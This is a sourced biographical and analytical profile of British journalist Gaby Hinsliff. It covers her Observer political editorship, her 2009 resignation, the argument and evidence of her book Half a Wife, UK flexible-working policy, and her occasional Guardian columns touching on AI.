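# Gaby Hinsliff: from Observer political editor to Guardian columnist

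## How did Hinsliff become the Observer's political editor, and why did she leave?

Gaby Hinsliff (born 1971) is a British political journalist. She spent nine years at the Observer, a national Sunday newspaper, and as its political editor from December 2004 to the autumn of 2009 she led its coverage of government and parliament. She gave up the post to have more time for her family and for writing. Her book on work and family, *Half a Wife*, came out in 2012, and she has been a Guardian columnist since September 2014.

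### The Observer and the Guardian

The Guardian and the Observer had the same owner throughout her time at the Observer. The Scott Trust, which owned the Guardian Media Group, bought the Observer from Lonrho for £27m in 1993, according to The Independent's *Ailing 'Observer' sacks second editor in just over a year*. Nineteen months later, The Independent reported, the group had made large savings, moved the staff into the Guardian's building and tried to repair the Observer's reputation, but its chairman still regarded the paper as a serious problem. He and his colleagues wanted the next editor to integrate it into the Guardian's operation.

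Each paper nevertheless kept its own political editor. In 2006, when Hinsliff was political editor of the Observer, the British journalism trade magazine Press Gazette described a separate Westminster team at the Guardian under Patrick Wintour.

### From Grimsby to Westminster

Hinsliff read English at Queens' College, Cambridge, and began her career in 1994 as a reporter on the Grimsby Evening Telegraph, a local daily in Lincolnshire. Two years later she moved to the Daily Mail, a conservative mass-market national newspaper, where she covered general news, then health, and then politics from 1997. Labour came to power under Tony Blair that year and was still in government when she left Westminster.

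By 1998 she was the Mail's chief political correspondent. In March 2000 she took the same title at the Observer, replacing Andy McSmith, who had gone to the Daily Telegraph. The Observer headhunted her, according to InPublishing's *Grazia appoints Gaby Hinsliff* (2012), a trade notice about a later job. She worked under the political editor, Kamal Ahmed, and succeeded him in December 2004. It was a conventional promotion, as she had reported politics for seven years, more than four of them under Ahmed.

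Hinsliff was 33 when she became political editor. Penguin's author page, *Gaby Hinsliff*, describes her as the youngest political editor of a national newspaper, and InPublishing calls her "the youngest political editor on Fleet Street" (the national press). The claim is plausible, but it comes from a publisher selling her book and a notice of a magazine's new signing, and neither gives the ages of other political editors. It probably means that she was the youngest in such a post at the time, rather than the youngest ever.

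### The lobby and the Sunday paper

A political editor works from the lobby, the group of accredited political reporters at Westminster. Prospect's *Sam Freedman* (2025) explains that lobby reporters have privileged access to official briefings and the prime minister's spokesperson. They usually represent major newspapers and broadcasters.

The formal briefings may be the less valuable part. When Downing Street recently abolished its afternoon sessions and kept the morning ones, lobby journalists protested. Officials replied that many of the protesters had rarely turned up. Baldwin found this reply reasonable in *The press that thinks it's the opposition*.

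Much of the work happens in private, on the condition that sources are not named. An LSE blog post, written during talk of a coup against a Labour leader, raised the question of whether reporters had made up the whole story. Correspondents outside Number 10 spoke of "sources" and "splits within cabinet", but until the day before, hardly any prominent Labour politicians had criticised the leader on the record. Readers had no way of telling whether the revolt was real or bored reporters had invented it.

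Politicians used the same channel against one another, and Hinsliff held her post during the long struggle between Blair and Gordon Brown, his chancellor and then his successor. In 2006, during a row over loans to the Labour Party, an unnamed former minister told Press Gazette's gossip column that Brown's camp had briefed a group of senior executives and political editors from the national papers that the row meant Blair must go. The claim rests on that one source and does not place Hinsliff among those briefed. But anyone in her job had to judge approaches of this kind, in which people who stood to gain from a damaging story offered it anonymously.

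In his memoir, reviewed in the New Statesman (2013), Brown's former spin doctor Damian McBride likens lobby reporters to baby birds cheeping to be fed. He says a reporter occasionally finds a proper story, then gives it up in exchange for something better from the spin doctor's "back pocket". McBride had an interest in making reporters look dependent on him, and the reviewer noted that the lobby thought little of him in return (Andrew Rawnsley of the Observer offered "pass the sickbag" as his verdict on the book). Still, the job carries the risk he describes, because a source who can supply stories can also offer them in exchange for silence. Brown removed McBride in April 2009 after a right-wing blogger from outside the lobby obtained emails about a plan to smear senior Conservatives, The Independent reported at the time.

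A Sunday paper's political editor has the added difficulty of finding stories that nobody else has, because the dailies have printed the week's news by Saturday. This was still expected in 2026, when the Sunday Times chose a new political editor. The paper's editor promised readers "authoritative and agenda-setting" journalism, according to Press Gazette's *UK political editors* (2026), and also wanted a good broadcaster.

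A Sunday paper has to keep an exclusive until Sunday, but a careful reporter puts the story to its subject before publication, often on Saturday. Press Gazette's *Observer and MoS revealed Desmond's £100,000 donation to Labour* describes how an exclusive could be lost in between. In 2002, while Hinsliff was the Observer's chief political correspondent, the Observer and the Mail on Sunday both found that Richard Desmond, who owned Express Newspapers, had given the Labour Party £100,000. They called to check the story on Saturday morning. By mid-afternoon, after what looked like deliberate leaking to limit the damage to the government, several other national papers were ringing Desmond's organisation, and most of the Sunday papers had the story. Andrew Marr, then the BBC's political editor, had made a similar complaint a week earlier, saying that when he rang to check a scoop, the prime minister's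 spokesman at once summoned the lobby journalists.

A week's work could therefore come to nothing on a Saturday, which made it the worst day for a political editor to be away.

### Her reporting

It is hard to establish from outside the paper how much news Hinsliff herself broke. The trade press's report of her departure and the longest independent profile of her both list her posts but name none of her stories. InPublishing credits her with twelve years of political coverage and interviews with David Cameron and Queen Rania of Jordan. The interviews are evidence of access, but none of these accounts mentions an exclusive of hers with consequences that can be traced.

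While Hinsliff was political editor, a story by one of her Observer colleagues changed government policy. On Sunday 8 January 2006 the paper reported that the education secretary, Ruth Kelly, had approved a Norfolk school's appointment of a PE teacher who was on the sex offenders register. Stewart wrote in *Kelly's nightmare fortnight* that the story was "buried on page five". Other papers took it up, further cases emerged, and after two weeks Kelly announced that all sex offenders would lose the right to work in schools. Education International's *UK* (2006) called the new rules tougher than expected. Press Gazette credits the scoop to Jamie Doward, who followed it with a freedom of information request. Hinsliff led the paper's political coverage in those weeks and probably had some part in the follow-up at Westminster, but this is a guess.

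### What she said in 2009

In 2007 Hinsliff took nine months off after the birth of her son, then returned to the same job for about two years.

Hinsliff announced her resignation on Twitter one morning in late September 2009. Barros's report, *Observer political editor resigns*, quotes two of her posts. In the first, she wrote "Just resigned from the Observer" and added that she was sad to go after nine years but "very excited about the future". In the second, she said she was "off to get a life". She was moving out of London to write and think, to take on projects she had never had time for, and to see "rather more of my husband and son".

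These posts are the best evidence of how she first chose to present the decision, and they are cheerful. She gave no figure for her hours, made no argument about working mothers, and neither complained about the paper nor mentioned its finances. She included her family last in a list that starts with writing. The Guardian announced 100 job cuts in the second week of November, but her departure had been under way for six weeks by then.

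Hinsliff explained her decision more fully at the start of November, in a farewell article of about 4,000 words in the Observer. The publisher Penguin calls the article "a sensation" and dates the resignation to that month, presumably because the article made it widely known. Readers took it to be about more than one journalist. In *Another one bites the dust*, a blog post written that week, Ogden-Newton (2009) wrote that Hinsliff had resigned because it was impossible to balance family and "the big job". She compared Hinsliff with another woman she knew, until recently the chief executive of a social enterprise, who had also cut back her work to be with her children and who told her that "things at the top have to change". On this reading, the problem was how employers design senior jobs.

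But *The Feral Beast* (2009), a media diary in the rival Independent, reported that some colleagues had "roundly condemned" Hinsliff. It quoted Jackie Ashley, a Guardian columnist, who said on a podcast that she was very saddened and that Hinsliff "has basically quit because she can't manage it". It also quoted Catherine Bennett, an Observer columnist, who "wasn't totally sympathetic" and thought many other jobs "infinitely harder to juggle than journalism".

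Two people are too few to justify the word "roundly", and Bennett's remark is mild. She is surely right that others have it harder, such as a nurse on night shifts with less money and less choice, but a job can be incompatible with a small child even if other jobs are worse. Ashley's remark is closer to the real disagreement. Nobody disputed that Hinsliff had found combining the job with a small child unmanageable, but Ashley put this down to Hinsliff herself, while Ogden-Newton put it down to the job.

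There is a little evidence for the second side. Beth Rigby, the political editor of Sky News, recalls in SheerLuxe's *My Interesting Job* that when she joined the lobby there was "maybe only one female political editor", and that there are now at least ten. She joined some fifteen years before the interview, roughly when Hinsliff left. Her count is from memory and doesn't explain why there were so few women. Parents of either sex seem to have kept facing the same choice. Prospect's *Ruth Davidson's resignation should change how we talk about mothers in politics*, written about a decade after Hinsliff's departure, describes parents in the lobby as constantly facing "tough calls", with home life often suffering. The increase Rigby describes suggests that the job was never closed to women as such, but it doesn't show how many of the ten have young children or what help they have at home.

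### What she said afterwards

Hinsliff gave a more detailed account in 2012, when she was promoting a book. She told the Canadian magazine Maclean's, in an interview published as *Get a 'wife'*, that "it was the best job in the world", but that she had begun to feel "more and more torn, more and more sleep deprived".

According to the interview, Hinsliff worked from Tuesday to Saturday at the Observer, and Saturday, when most families are at home together, was her busiest day. She and her husband divided bedtimes according to who was working late. Even with two professional incomes and a full-time nanny, they relied on favours from relatives and friends during the autumn party conferences, the busiest time of the year, when political reporters follow the parties out of London.

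Hinsliff concluded from it that people who are happy in that kind of job with small children either have a partner whose work is much more low-key or are very comfortable delegating the child care. Her husband's job was not low-key, and she was evidently not comfortable delegating. Her rule explains how some of her colleagues could manage what she could not, without assuming that they were tougher. It also shifts the focus from the woman to the couple, as her book would later do.

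According to Maclean's account, Hinsliff's husband had been offered a good job outside London, in an area where living was much cheaper. The Twitter posts do not mention this. It is consistent with what she said in 2009, when she announced the move but not why they had chosen that place. It does make the decision look less risky, because the family could absorb the loss of a political editor's salary more easily than many could.

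The best-known detail of the story, the 60-hour week, has a weaker source than the rest. It comes from her publisher and does not appear in the Twitter posts or the Maclean's interview. According to Penguin's author page, she decided in 2009 that she had "had enough of 60-hour weeks". According to the book summary on Penguin's British site, she realised that she could not work such weeks, spend time with her child and expect to stay happily married. Twelve hours a day, five days a week, is easy to believe of a political editor, but 60 is a round number in text written to sell a book and is better read as an estimate.

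In 2012 she also spoke frankly about what she had lost by leaving. When she applied for a mortgage after the move, she wrote "journalist" under occupation, then had to add "freelance", which she found "very strange". She said people in her position tend to apologise for themselves with phrases like "I used to be", because they are accustomed to judging themselves by title and rank. She missed the rush of a large organisation, but when she thought of what she had given up for her rank, she told Maclean's, "I mind less not having it".

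## What does Half a Wife argue, and does the argument hold?

Hinsliff wrote *Half a Wife: The Working Family's Guide to Getting a Life Back*, published in January 2012, as a freelance after leaving the Observer. The book is partly a memoir of her decision to leave and partly an argument that families like hers, in which both parents work, lack about two days a week of domestic work. Somebody has to spend that time mainly on the home and the children, and according to the publisher's description, that person "definitely doesn't need to be a woman".

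### Two days a week

Maclean's reported that Hinsliff had calculated the figure of two days, but didn't explain how. The figure can't cover all of a family's domestic work. Prospect's *How feminism forgot motherhood* (2019) cites official figures from 2016 in which British men did an average of 16 hours a week, including childcare, and women did 26. A couple at those averages does 42 hours, or more than five eight-hour days. Hinsliff's two days make sense as the work that can't be done in the evenings or at weekends, such as doing the school run, looking after a sick child and letting in the plumber. The figure is a rule of thumb, and a family with a newborn will need more time than a family with a teenager. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because a family that is short of one day or three still has to decide who will do the work.

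She offers four ways to do it. Two partners with flexible hours can divide the work, relatives can take it on, the family can pay someone, or one parent can go part-time, as she did.

Relatives are the cheapest answer, but not every family has them nearby. The writer Emma Lee-Potter, discussing the book on her blog, recalled that her mother had kept a career she adored by asking a favourite aunt to move in. Paid help is easier to arrange and lets both parents keep earning their full salaries, though the helper's wages come out of them.

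Hinsliff's own experience raises a problem for the paid version of half a wife. She and her husband had a full-time nanny, who covered more days than half a wife would, but Hinsliff still resigned because she wanted more time with her son, which no nanny could give her. Only the arrangements in which a parent works less provide that time, and they are also the ones that reduce a parent's pay.

### What the two days cost

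Two parents who each work five days a week can free two days between them if each drops to four days, or if one stays full-time and the other drops to three. If they earn the same, either arrangement cuts the household's pre-tax pay by a fifth, because they work eight days instead of ten. Either also leaves a small child needing three days of care from somebody else, provided that parents who each work four days take different days off.

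The result changes when the salaries are unequal. Suppose one parent earns £40,000 and the other £25,000, and their employers pay them in proportion to the days they work.

| Arrangement | Paid days left | Pay lost a year | Share of joint pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each parent works four days | 8 | £13,000 | 20% |
| Lower earner works three days | 8 | £10,000 | 15% |
| Higher earner works three days | 8 | £16,000 | 25% |

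The couple saves £3,000 a year if the lower earner does all the cutting back, and the lower earner is usually the woman. So even a couple with no view about who belongs at home can end up with the woman cutting back. In 2008, 38 per cent of British women with dependent children worked part-time, compared with 7 per cent of men. These figures come from *Flexible Working*, the 2010 report of the Family Friendly Working Hours Taskforce, a government-appointed group that included Hinsliff.

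The effect on careers is harder to express in money. The taskforce cited research on "downgrading", in which a woman who moves to part-time work also drops to a less skilled job. Downgrading affected up to 29 per cent of women leaving full-time professional and corporate management posts. Among women in highly skilled occupations, the rate was 35 to 41 per cent for those who changed employer at the same time, but only 8 to 18 per cent for those who stayed. A mother who wants a shorter week is therefore much less likely to be downgraded if she negotiates it with her current employer.

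The taskforce also gave a part-time pay gap of 39.4 per cent. This compares the hourly pay of women who work part-time with that of men who work full-time, and part-time jobs cluster in low-paid sectors such as shops and hotels. So a solicitor who drops from five days to three at the same firm does not lose 39 per cent of her hourly rate, though she may well lose her next promotion.

These figures do not separate four-day weeks from three-day ones, so they cannot show which arrangement is better for the couple's two careers. That depends on how employers penalise shorter hours. If the damage grows with each day given up, two parents working four days would each suffer only a little. But if employers mark down anyone who is not full-time, both careers would be damaged, and it would be better to protect one. There is some reason to fear the second case, since the taskforce found that many employees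 expected that just asking for shorter hours would make them look uncommitted.

In one survey that the taskforce used, part-time work was available to 52 per cent of women but only 25 per cent of men, and two in five men were afraid to ask for flexible working in case it harmed their prospects. Much of the book's argument depends on this difficulty for fathers. Hinsliff told Maclean's that fathers' decisions about their jobs limit what their partners can decide about theirs. Yet her own household followed the usual pattern. She was the one who went part-time, and she conceded that her husband was "not exactly a domestic goddess".

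### Does sharing the housework prevent divorce?

Hinsliff also appealed to self-interest. She told Maclean's that a couple's risk of divorce doubles when "both partners work" and the woman is left with all the housework, but that sharing the housework cancels the extra risk.

She did not name a study in the interview, but the source is almost certainly *Men's unpaid work and divorce* (2010) by Wendy Sigle-Rushton of the London School of Economics, published in Feminist Economics. The numbers and the press coverage both match. Mondaq's *How to avoid divorce* quotes a Daily Telegraph headline from May 2010, "Divorce twice as likely when husbands neglect housework".

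Sigle-Rushton used the British Cohort Study, which followed some 16,000 children born in one week of 1970. She selected about 3,500 married couples whose first child was in the study and who were still together five years later. In 1975 the mothers said how many of a short list of household and childcare tasks their husbands had done in the previous week. Just over half of the husbands had done one or none, and about a quarter had done three or four, the highest score. Around 20 per cent of the couples had divorced by the time the child was 16.

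Family Law's *Couples less likely to divorce if husband helps with housework* (2010) gives the main results. Sigle-Rushton used couples in which the mother stayed at home and the father did little as the baseline. The risk of divorce was 97 per cent higher where the mother had a job and the father still did little. There was no extra risk where the mother had a job and the father was in the most active group.

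Hinsliff reported the finding fairly, but her wording stretches it in two places. "Both partners work" suggests two full-time jobs. Nearly a third of the mothers in the sample had paid work, and only 5 per cent of those worked full-time, which comes to fewer than 60 women, so the result is really about mothers with part-time jobs. The most active fathers had done three or four tasks in a week. A man could meet that standard for "sharing" the work by doing the shopping, putting the child to bed and washing up once, which is far less than half the housework.

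It is also unclear whether husbands' help at home caused marriages to last. Men who helped at home in 1975 were unusual, and they may have been easier to stay married to for other reasons. A wife who was already unhappy may have remembered fewer of her husband's efforts, or taken a job because she expected to need one.

Sigle-Rushton tested an economic theory that marriage benefits couples because the partners specialise, one in earning and the other in running the home. In that theory, a father who does housework gives up some of the benefit. She found that fathers' domestic work was associated with more stable marriages whether or not the mother had a job, and that the most stable marriages were those in which the mother stayed at home and the father was active in domestic work. This supports Hinsliff's case for sharing, but gives less support to the idea that sharing matters especially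 for two-earner couples.

The larger difficulty is that these couples had their first child in 1970, when most mothers of small children stayed at home, and Hinsliff was addressing parents forty years later. Evidence on later couples is weaker. Wiltshire (2014), in a thesis based on two large British household surveys, found only weak and inconsistent signs of a link between women's employment and break-up. *Domestic divisions of work and couple dissolution in the UK* covered 1992 to 2008 and counted each partner's total hours of paid and unpaid work. It tested the hypothesis that equal arrangements would protect cohabiting couples and traditional ones would protect marriages, and found only partial support.

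In the United States, the sociologist Alexandra Killewald found that for couples married since the mid-1970s, neither the wife's employment nor the division of housework made much difference to the risk of divorce, but whether the husband had a full-time job still mattered. She summarised the study in Work in Progress' *How work, gender norms and money shape the risk of divorce* (2016). Live Science's *Unequal Division of Labor in Marriage Ups Risk of Divorce* reports that the chance of divorce in the next year was 3.3 per cent where the husband involuntarily lacked a full-time job and 2.5 per cent where he had one. The higher figure is for men who had lost a job or could find only part-time work, so it doesn't describe a father who chooses to go down to four days.

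Hinsliff's claim was a reasonable summary of the best-known British study at the time, but it was probably too strong as a prediction for a couple reading her book in 2012. The case for sharing housework doesn't depend on the claim, since unfairness is a good enough reason to stop dividing it unequally.

### Who can afford it?

The press extracts printed with the 2013 paperback of Hinsliff's *Half a Wife* were positive, though the publisher chose them. The Evening Standard called the book important, and the Sunday Times advised politicians to take note. The reviewer for the Observer, Hinsliff's former employer, found her ideas good and picked out her remark that Wi-Fi and the BlackBerry had done as much for working women as the pill.

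The most serious objection came from a sympathetic reader, Walker (2012), whose *Guess what?* appeared in the Independent the week the book was published. Walker praised Hinsliff's understanding of working mothers and agreed that both parents should make up the half wife between them. But she thought this would "probably not" work in Britain because, she wrote, young couples could not afford housing or childcare and worked longer hours than anyone else in Europe. She blamed "not having enough in the first place" rather than the wish to have it all.

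Walker gave no figures for Britain, and she may have overstated her case on hours. The taskforce cited a European survey in which 85 per cent of British workers said their hours fitted well or very well with family and social life, against an EU average of 79 per cent. The evidence on money supports her. Among employees who could have worked part-time and had not, 66 per cent said they could not afford to. The couple in the table above loses at least £10,000 a year and saves only two days of childcare. The arithmetic of *Half a Wife* is correct, but it does not help a family whose rent takes most of one salary.

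Hinsliff in effect replies that these obstacles are political. She told Maclean's that politics is "in every corner of your life" if you have children, and she named working hours, childcare and the cost of property as results of government decisions. Walker's list is nearly the same, so the two agree about the obstacles but differ over whether a family should treat them as fixed.

Hinsliff wanted government and employers to create more flexible hours, job-sharing and work from home. In a passage from Grazia that Lee-Potter quotes, she admitted that she was lucky to have a trade like writing, which can be done from an office or a kitchen, but argued that "a little corporate and political imagination" could make other careers as adaptable. Lee-Potter, who had also left a newspaper to freelance at home, cautioned that her own daughter, then 20, had watched her do it and was horrified by the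 insecurity and solitude.

This is an incomplete answer to Walker. Flexible hours can deal with long days and make it easier for a parent to stay in a good job, but they don't lower rents or nursery fees. Hinsliff's family had dealt with housing costs by leaving London.

### The taskforce of 2010

Hinsliff had already had a chance to see how government approached the problem, as a member of the Family Friendly Working Hours Taskforce. Yvette Cooper, the work and pensions secretary, set it up in November 2009, weeks after Hinsliff announced her resignation. Its 23 members included the main employers' and trade union federations, BT, the supermarket chain Asda and several government departments. Hinsliff is listed simply as "Gaby Hinsliff (Journalist)". The taskforce's collective report does not record who argued for what, so its conclusions cannot be attributed to her.

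The taskforce's own figures suggested that flexible work was already common. Some 91 per cent of employees had access to at least one form of it, and of the employers who had received requests in the previous year, only 9 per cent had refused any. But good jobs with shorter hours were scarce. Just 7 per cent of managers and senior officials worked flexibly, compared with 57 per cent of people in sales and customer service. Recruitment agencies had little reason to help, because placing two part-time staff could mean twice the work for the same fee.

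Its recommendations fell under three headings:

- **Employers.** Government should bring business representatives together to agree and promote a business case for flexible working, improve the advice on its website for firms, and help small companies that have no personnel department.
- **The public sector.** Managers should consider how a job could be done flexibly before advertising it, and the advertisement should make any flexibility clear.
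- **Recruitment.** Government should work with agencies to stimulate the market for good flexible jobs, and Jobcentre Plus, the state employment service, should train its staff to raise the subject with employers.

The taskforce chose to encourage employers "rather than legislating", and it left childcare, maternity pay and parental leave outside its scope. It even advised against using the phrase "family friendly" with employers. These choices were tactically sensible for a group that had to satisfy both employers and unions, but they did not address two of Walker's three obstacles, housing and childcare costs. The business case rests heavily on surveys of employers' own impressions, such as one in which 58 per cent of small and medium-sized firms reported better productivity.

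Cooper accepted every recommendation on 29 March 2010, six weeks before Labour lost office. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *Flexibility for the future*, she promised a new group of business leaders to promote flexible working, and said that by April 2011 Jobcentre Plus would have a system for routinely asking employers whether a vacancy could be flexible. Her department would open all its externally advertised jobs to flexible working unless there was a valid business reason against it. HRreview's *Every employer should champion flexible working says minister* reported that new Cabinet Office guidance would extend that presumption across the public sector.

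### The right to request, from 2003 to 2027

The larger changes since then have come through legislation, which the taskforce had decided not to recommend. In 2003, parents of children under six, or of disabled children, gained the right to request flexible working after 26 weeks in a job. The government extended this right to parents of children up to 16 in 2009, and to all employees in 2014. Since April 2024, as Blake Morgan's *Improving access to flexible working* explains, employees have been able to make a request from their first day in a job.

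In 2026 employees still have only a right to ask for flexible working. They can make two requests a year, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, and the employer must consult before refusing and must have one of eight statutory reasons, such as extra cost. But the employer does not have to explain the decision. The government's *Factsheet* (2026) says this has led employers to refuse some requests they could reasonably have met.

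The Employment Rights Act 2025 tightens the rules. Employers will be able to refuse only where refusal is reasonable, and they will have to explain why. Before refusing, they will have to follow a set procedure for discussing alternatives. The Department for Business and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026) consultation on that procedure drew more than 1,000 responses, and the government published its decisions on 15 September. Make UK, the manufacturers' organisation, expects both changes to take effect in October 2027.

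It is uncertain how much difference they will make. According to the factsheet, the Act does not create an entitlement to work flexibly, and Crossland notes that it adds no penalties. Employees have brought an average of only 130 tribunal cases a year on the subject since 2014. Most of the effect will have to come from managers who try to write down a reason for refusing a request and find that they don't have a good one.

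The law is more favourable to the couple with ten paid days than it was when Hinsliff published the book. Either parent can ask for a four-day week from the first day of a new job, though they would still lose the pay. Working from home has also become much more common, and about two in five British employees did it at least some of the time by April 2026, according to King's College London's *Fatherhood and remote working*. It saves the journey and makes the school run possible, but a parent working at home is still working a paid day, so the family is still two days short.

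## How did she become a Guardian columnist, and when did AI enter the column?

Hinsliff became a Guardian columnist in September 2014, five years after resigning from the Observer. In the meantime she freelanced, joined the women's magazine Grazia and wrote a column for the Times. Her earliest known piece on AI appeared in about May 2023.

### From freelance work to the Guardian

Her farewell article in the Observer led to a blog, IUsedToBeSomebody, and to *Half a Wife*. According to Penguin, she appeared regularly on Radio 4, Sky News, ITV and the BBC, and wrote for publications "from the Guardian to Grazia". Penguin's note mentions no post at either, so it probably describes the years before July 2012. If so, editors at both already knew her work when they gave her a column.

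Grazia made Hinsliff its political editor-at-large in 2012. The job included a weekly column from 3 July and interviews with world figures. Her title resembled her old one at the Observer, but InPublishing mentions no team to lead or daily news to cover. She was now writing for readers of a magazine that mixed fashion and popular culture with world news. Its editor-in-chief, Jane Bruton, wanted her to give them an insight into the "power players shaping their lives". Hinsliff said that young women had a "real desire to get to grips with politics", and hoped that more politicians would take their votes seriously.

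Her column for the Times ended in July 2014. Its start date is less clear, but the announcement of her Grazia job doesn't mention the column, so it probably began after the announcement.

The Guardian announced her appointment the same month. InPublishing's *Gaby Hinsliff to join Guardian as writer and columnist* reported that her column would run on the paper's Comment pages and on Comment is Free, its opinion site, and that she would also write in-depth pieces. She kept her weekly Grazia column. Hinsliff said that joining the Guardian "feels like coming home", as the paper had the same owner as the Observer, where she had been political editor.

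### What a columnist does

A political editor has to cover whatever the government and the parties do that week, and is responsible for the stories the paper misses. A columnist writes regular signed articles that argue a view, and has much more choice of subject.

That summer the Guardian hired Rafael Behr of the New Statesman, another former political editor, as a columnist, and his terms give some idea of what the job involved. According to InPublishing's *Guardian appoints Rafael Behr as political columnist*, he would write a weekly column, reported essays and quick responses to political news, and would report to Jonathan Freedland, the executive editor for opinion. So the job still involved some reporting, but the paper did not rely on him for its political news.

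Behr's column was to be "Westminster-based". The announcement of Hinsliff's job set no such limit, and Freedland called her as shrewd an observer "of contemporary life as she is of British politics". Editors tend to praise people they have just hired, but the description fits her later work. Her titles from the spring and summer of 2026 include pieces on burnout, the cost of caring for elderly parents and rape allegations on a reality television show. That range allows her to write about AI when it affects a school or an office, even if no minister has spoken about it.

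A columnist also depends less on the lobby, because published material is often enough for an argument. In June 2023, in an example that didn't involve Hinsliff, The Times led its front page with a warning from Matt Clifford, an adviser on AI to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI systems could be powerful enough to "kill many humans" within two years. The Church Times, an Anglican weekly, compared this with Clifford's full answer, parts of which he had angrily posted on Twitter. He had said "The truth is no one knows", and had put two years "at the very most bullish end of the spectrum". A commentator needed no private briefing to see that the front page had turned the extreme end of a range into a forecast. But a columnist who does no reporting has to wait for someone else to publish the evidence, as Clifford did with the transcript.

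### The pieces on AI

Four of Hinsliff's Guardian pieces are known to concern AI, at least in part.

| Date | Title | Form |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2023 (unconfirmed) | "If bosses fail to check AI's onward march..." | Column |
| Unknown | "Would you entrust a child's life to a chatbot?..." | Column |
| June 2026 | "Why would you put a toxic product..." | Interview with Beeban Kidron |
| July 2026 | "Meta's smartglasses mean any child can be covertly filmed..." | Column |

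The only independent accounts of these pieces are short summaries of the two from 2026 on Journalist.net, a media database. Software wrote the summaries, so they are weak evidence of Hinsliff's views. There is no known reply by a named writer, think tank, campaigner or MP, and no known broadcast in which she discusses AI. Some probably exist, because national newspaper columns usually draw a response. The titles are also weak evidence of her arguments, because editors usually write a newspaper's headlines. The full title of the chatbot column mentions a failure to regulate AI, but doesn't specify what rules she would support or who would enforce them.

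The column about bosses is the earliest with even an approximate date. Its full title warns bosses that their own jobs will be "written out of the script", a pun that would suit May 2023, when Hollywood screenwriters went on strike partly over the use of AI. But the strike lasted until late September, so the pun doesn't show which month the column appeared.

The chatbot column could have appeared several months before May 2023, though probably after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made chatbots a subject for general columnists. Hinsliff may also have touched on AI in her first eight years at the paper, perhaps in a column about automation and jobs. It is therefore impossible to say when AI first entered the column, but it had probably done so by the middle of 2023.

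By then AI was front-page news, as the Clifford story shows, so Hinsliff was not unusually early in writing about it. The title of her column is about people losing their jobs, a much more ordinary worry than the one on the front page of the Times.

The interview with Kidron only partly belongs on the list. Kidron is a film director who became a campaigner for children's safety online, and she sits in the House of Lords and belongs to no party. The interview's full title refers to big tech's "tobacco moment", a comparison Kidron also makes elsewhere. Chunn (2026), in *Baroness Beeban Kidron Welcomes the “Tobacco Moment” for US Social Media Companies*, reports her view that a lawsuit in California against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, could be such a moment for social media. Her argument is about a whole industry, and AI is one concern among several.

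The interview also appeared in a month when the British government was deciding what to do about children and social media. On 16 June 2026 it confirmed plans to stop platforms from offering their services to under-16s, with protections expected from spring 2027. A few days earlier, Demarco (2026) had cautioned in *Beyond a ban*, a blog post for Save the Children, that the urgency of the debate risked narrowing people's thinking. An interview with the best-known campaigner on the subject was an obvious commission that month, even without any special interest in AI.

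The smartglasses column, too, was about something already in the news. The glasses look ordinary but can record video discreetly. *Why smart glasses threaten privacy of women and children* (Hummel, 2026) described online videos of people who said they had not known anyone was filming them. Meta dominated the market, Apple and Google were developing similar products, and one research firm projected that sales would rise from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $14.4 billion in 2033. Then, on 11 July, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Meta had added a safeguard but was reportedly also testing a "super-sensing" prototype.

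Covert filming can be done with a small camera and no AI, but the title of Hinsliff's column includes the question of how to tackle the risk "in the age of AI". According to the summary on Journalist.net, the connection is that generative AI, software that produces text, images or other media on request, can turn stolen photos into abusive images.

### How much of her work concerns AI?

The only available count covers April to August 2026. Journalist.net lists 24 Guardian items under Hinsliff's name for those months, and its summaries mention AI for two of them (8 per cent), the Kidron interview and the smartglasses column. One of the 24 is a live blog rather than a column, but excluding it barely changes the share.

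Only the smartglasses column has AI in its title, while 18 of the 24 titles name a politician or a political party. Andy Burnham, who was replacing Keir Starmer as prime minister, appears in five of them, not counting the live blog.

A change of prime minister during these months left a political columnist less room for other subjects, so she may write about AI more often in a quieter year. But both pieces appeared within two months of each other, when children and technology were prominent in the news, so the count may just as easily exaggerate her usual interest. The summaries could also have missed a passage about AI in a column on another subject.

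At the same rate of publication, Hinsliff would have written about 190 pieces between May 2023 and August 2026. The four known pieces on AI would make up about 2 per cent of these, assuming the chatbot column falls within that period. If the 8 per cent share held throughout, there would be about 16, most of them not yet identified. On either estimate, no more than one in ten of her pieces would be about AI.

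She has also written for Prospect, which listed nine articles by her as of April 2025. None has AI in its title. The articles cover subjects such as Brexit, Theresa May, strict schools, Covid-19 and the television channel GB News. Most of these subjects date from before ChatGPT, when few political journalists were writing about AI, so the list is weak evidence about her interest in it since then.

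On this evidence, AI is still only an occasional subject of Hinsliff's column. There may be a pattern in her choice of topics, since one of the four titles is about jobs and the other three are about children, the two concerns she brought together in *Half a Wife*. With so few pieces, this could be chance, or the choice of an editor who knew her earlier work. But it fits a columnist who writes about AI because of her interest in families and workplaces, and who has so far shown no sign of following the technology for its own sake.
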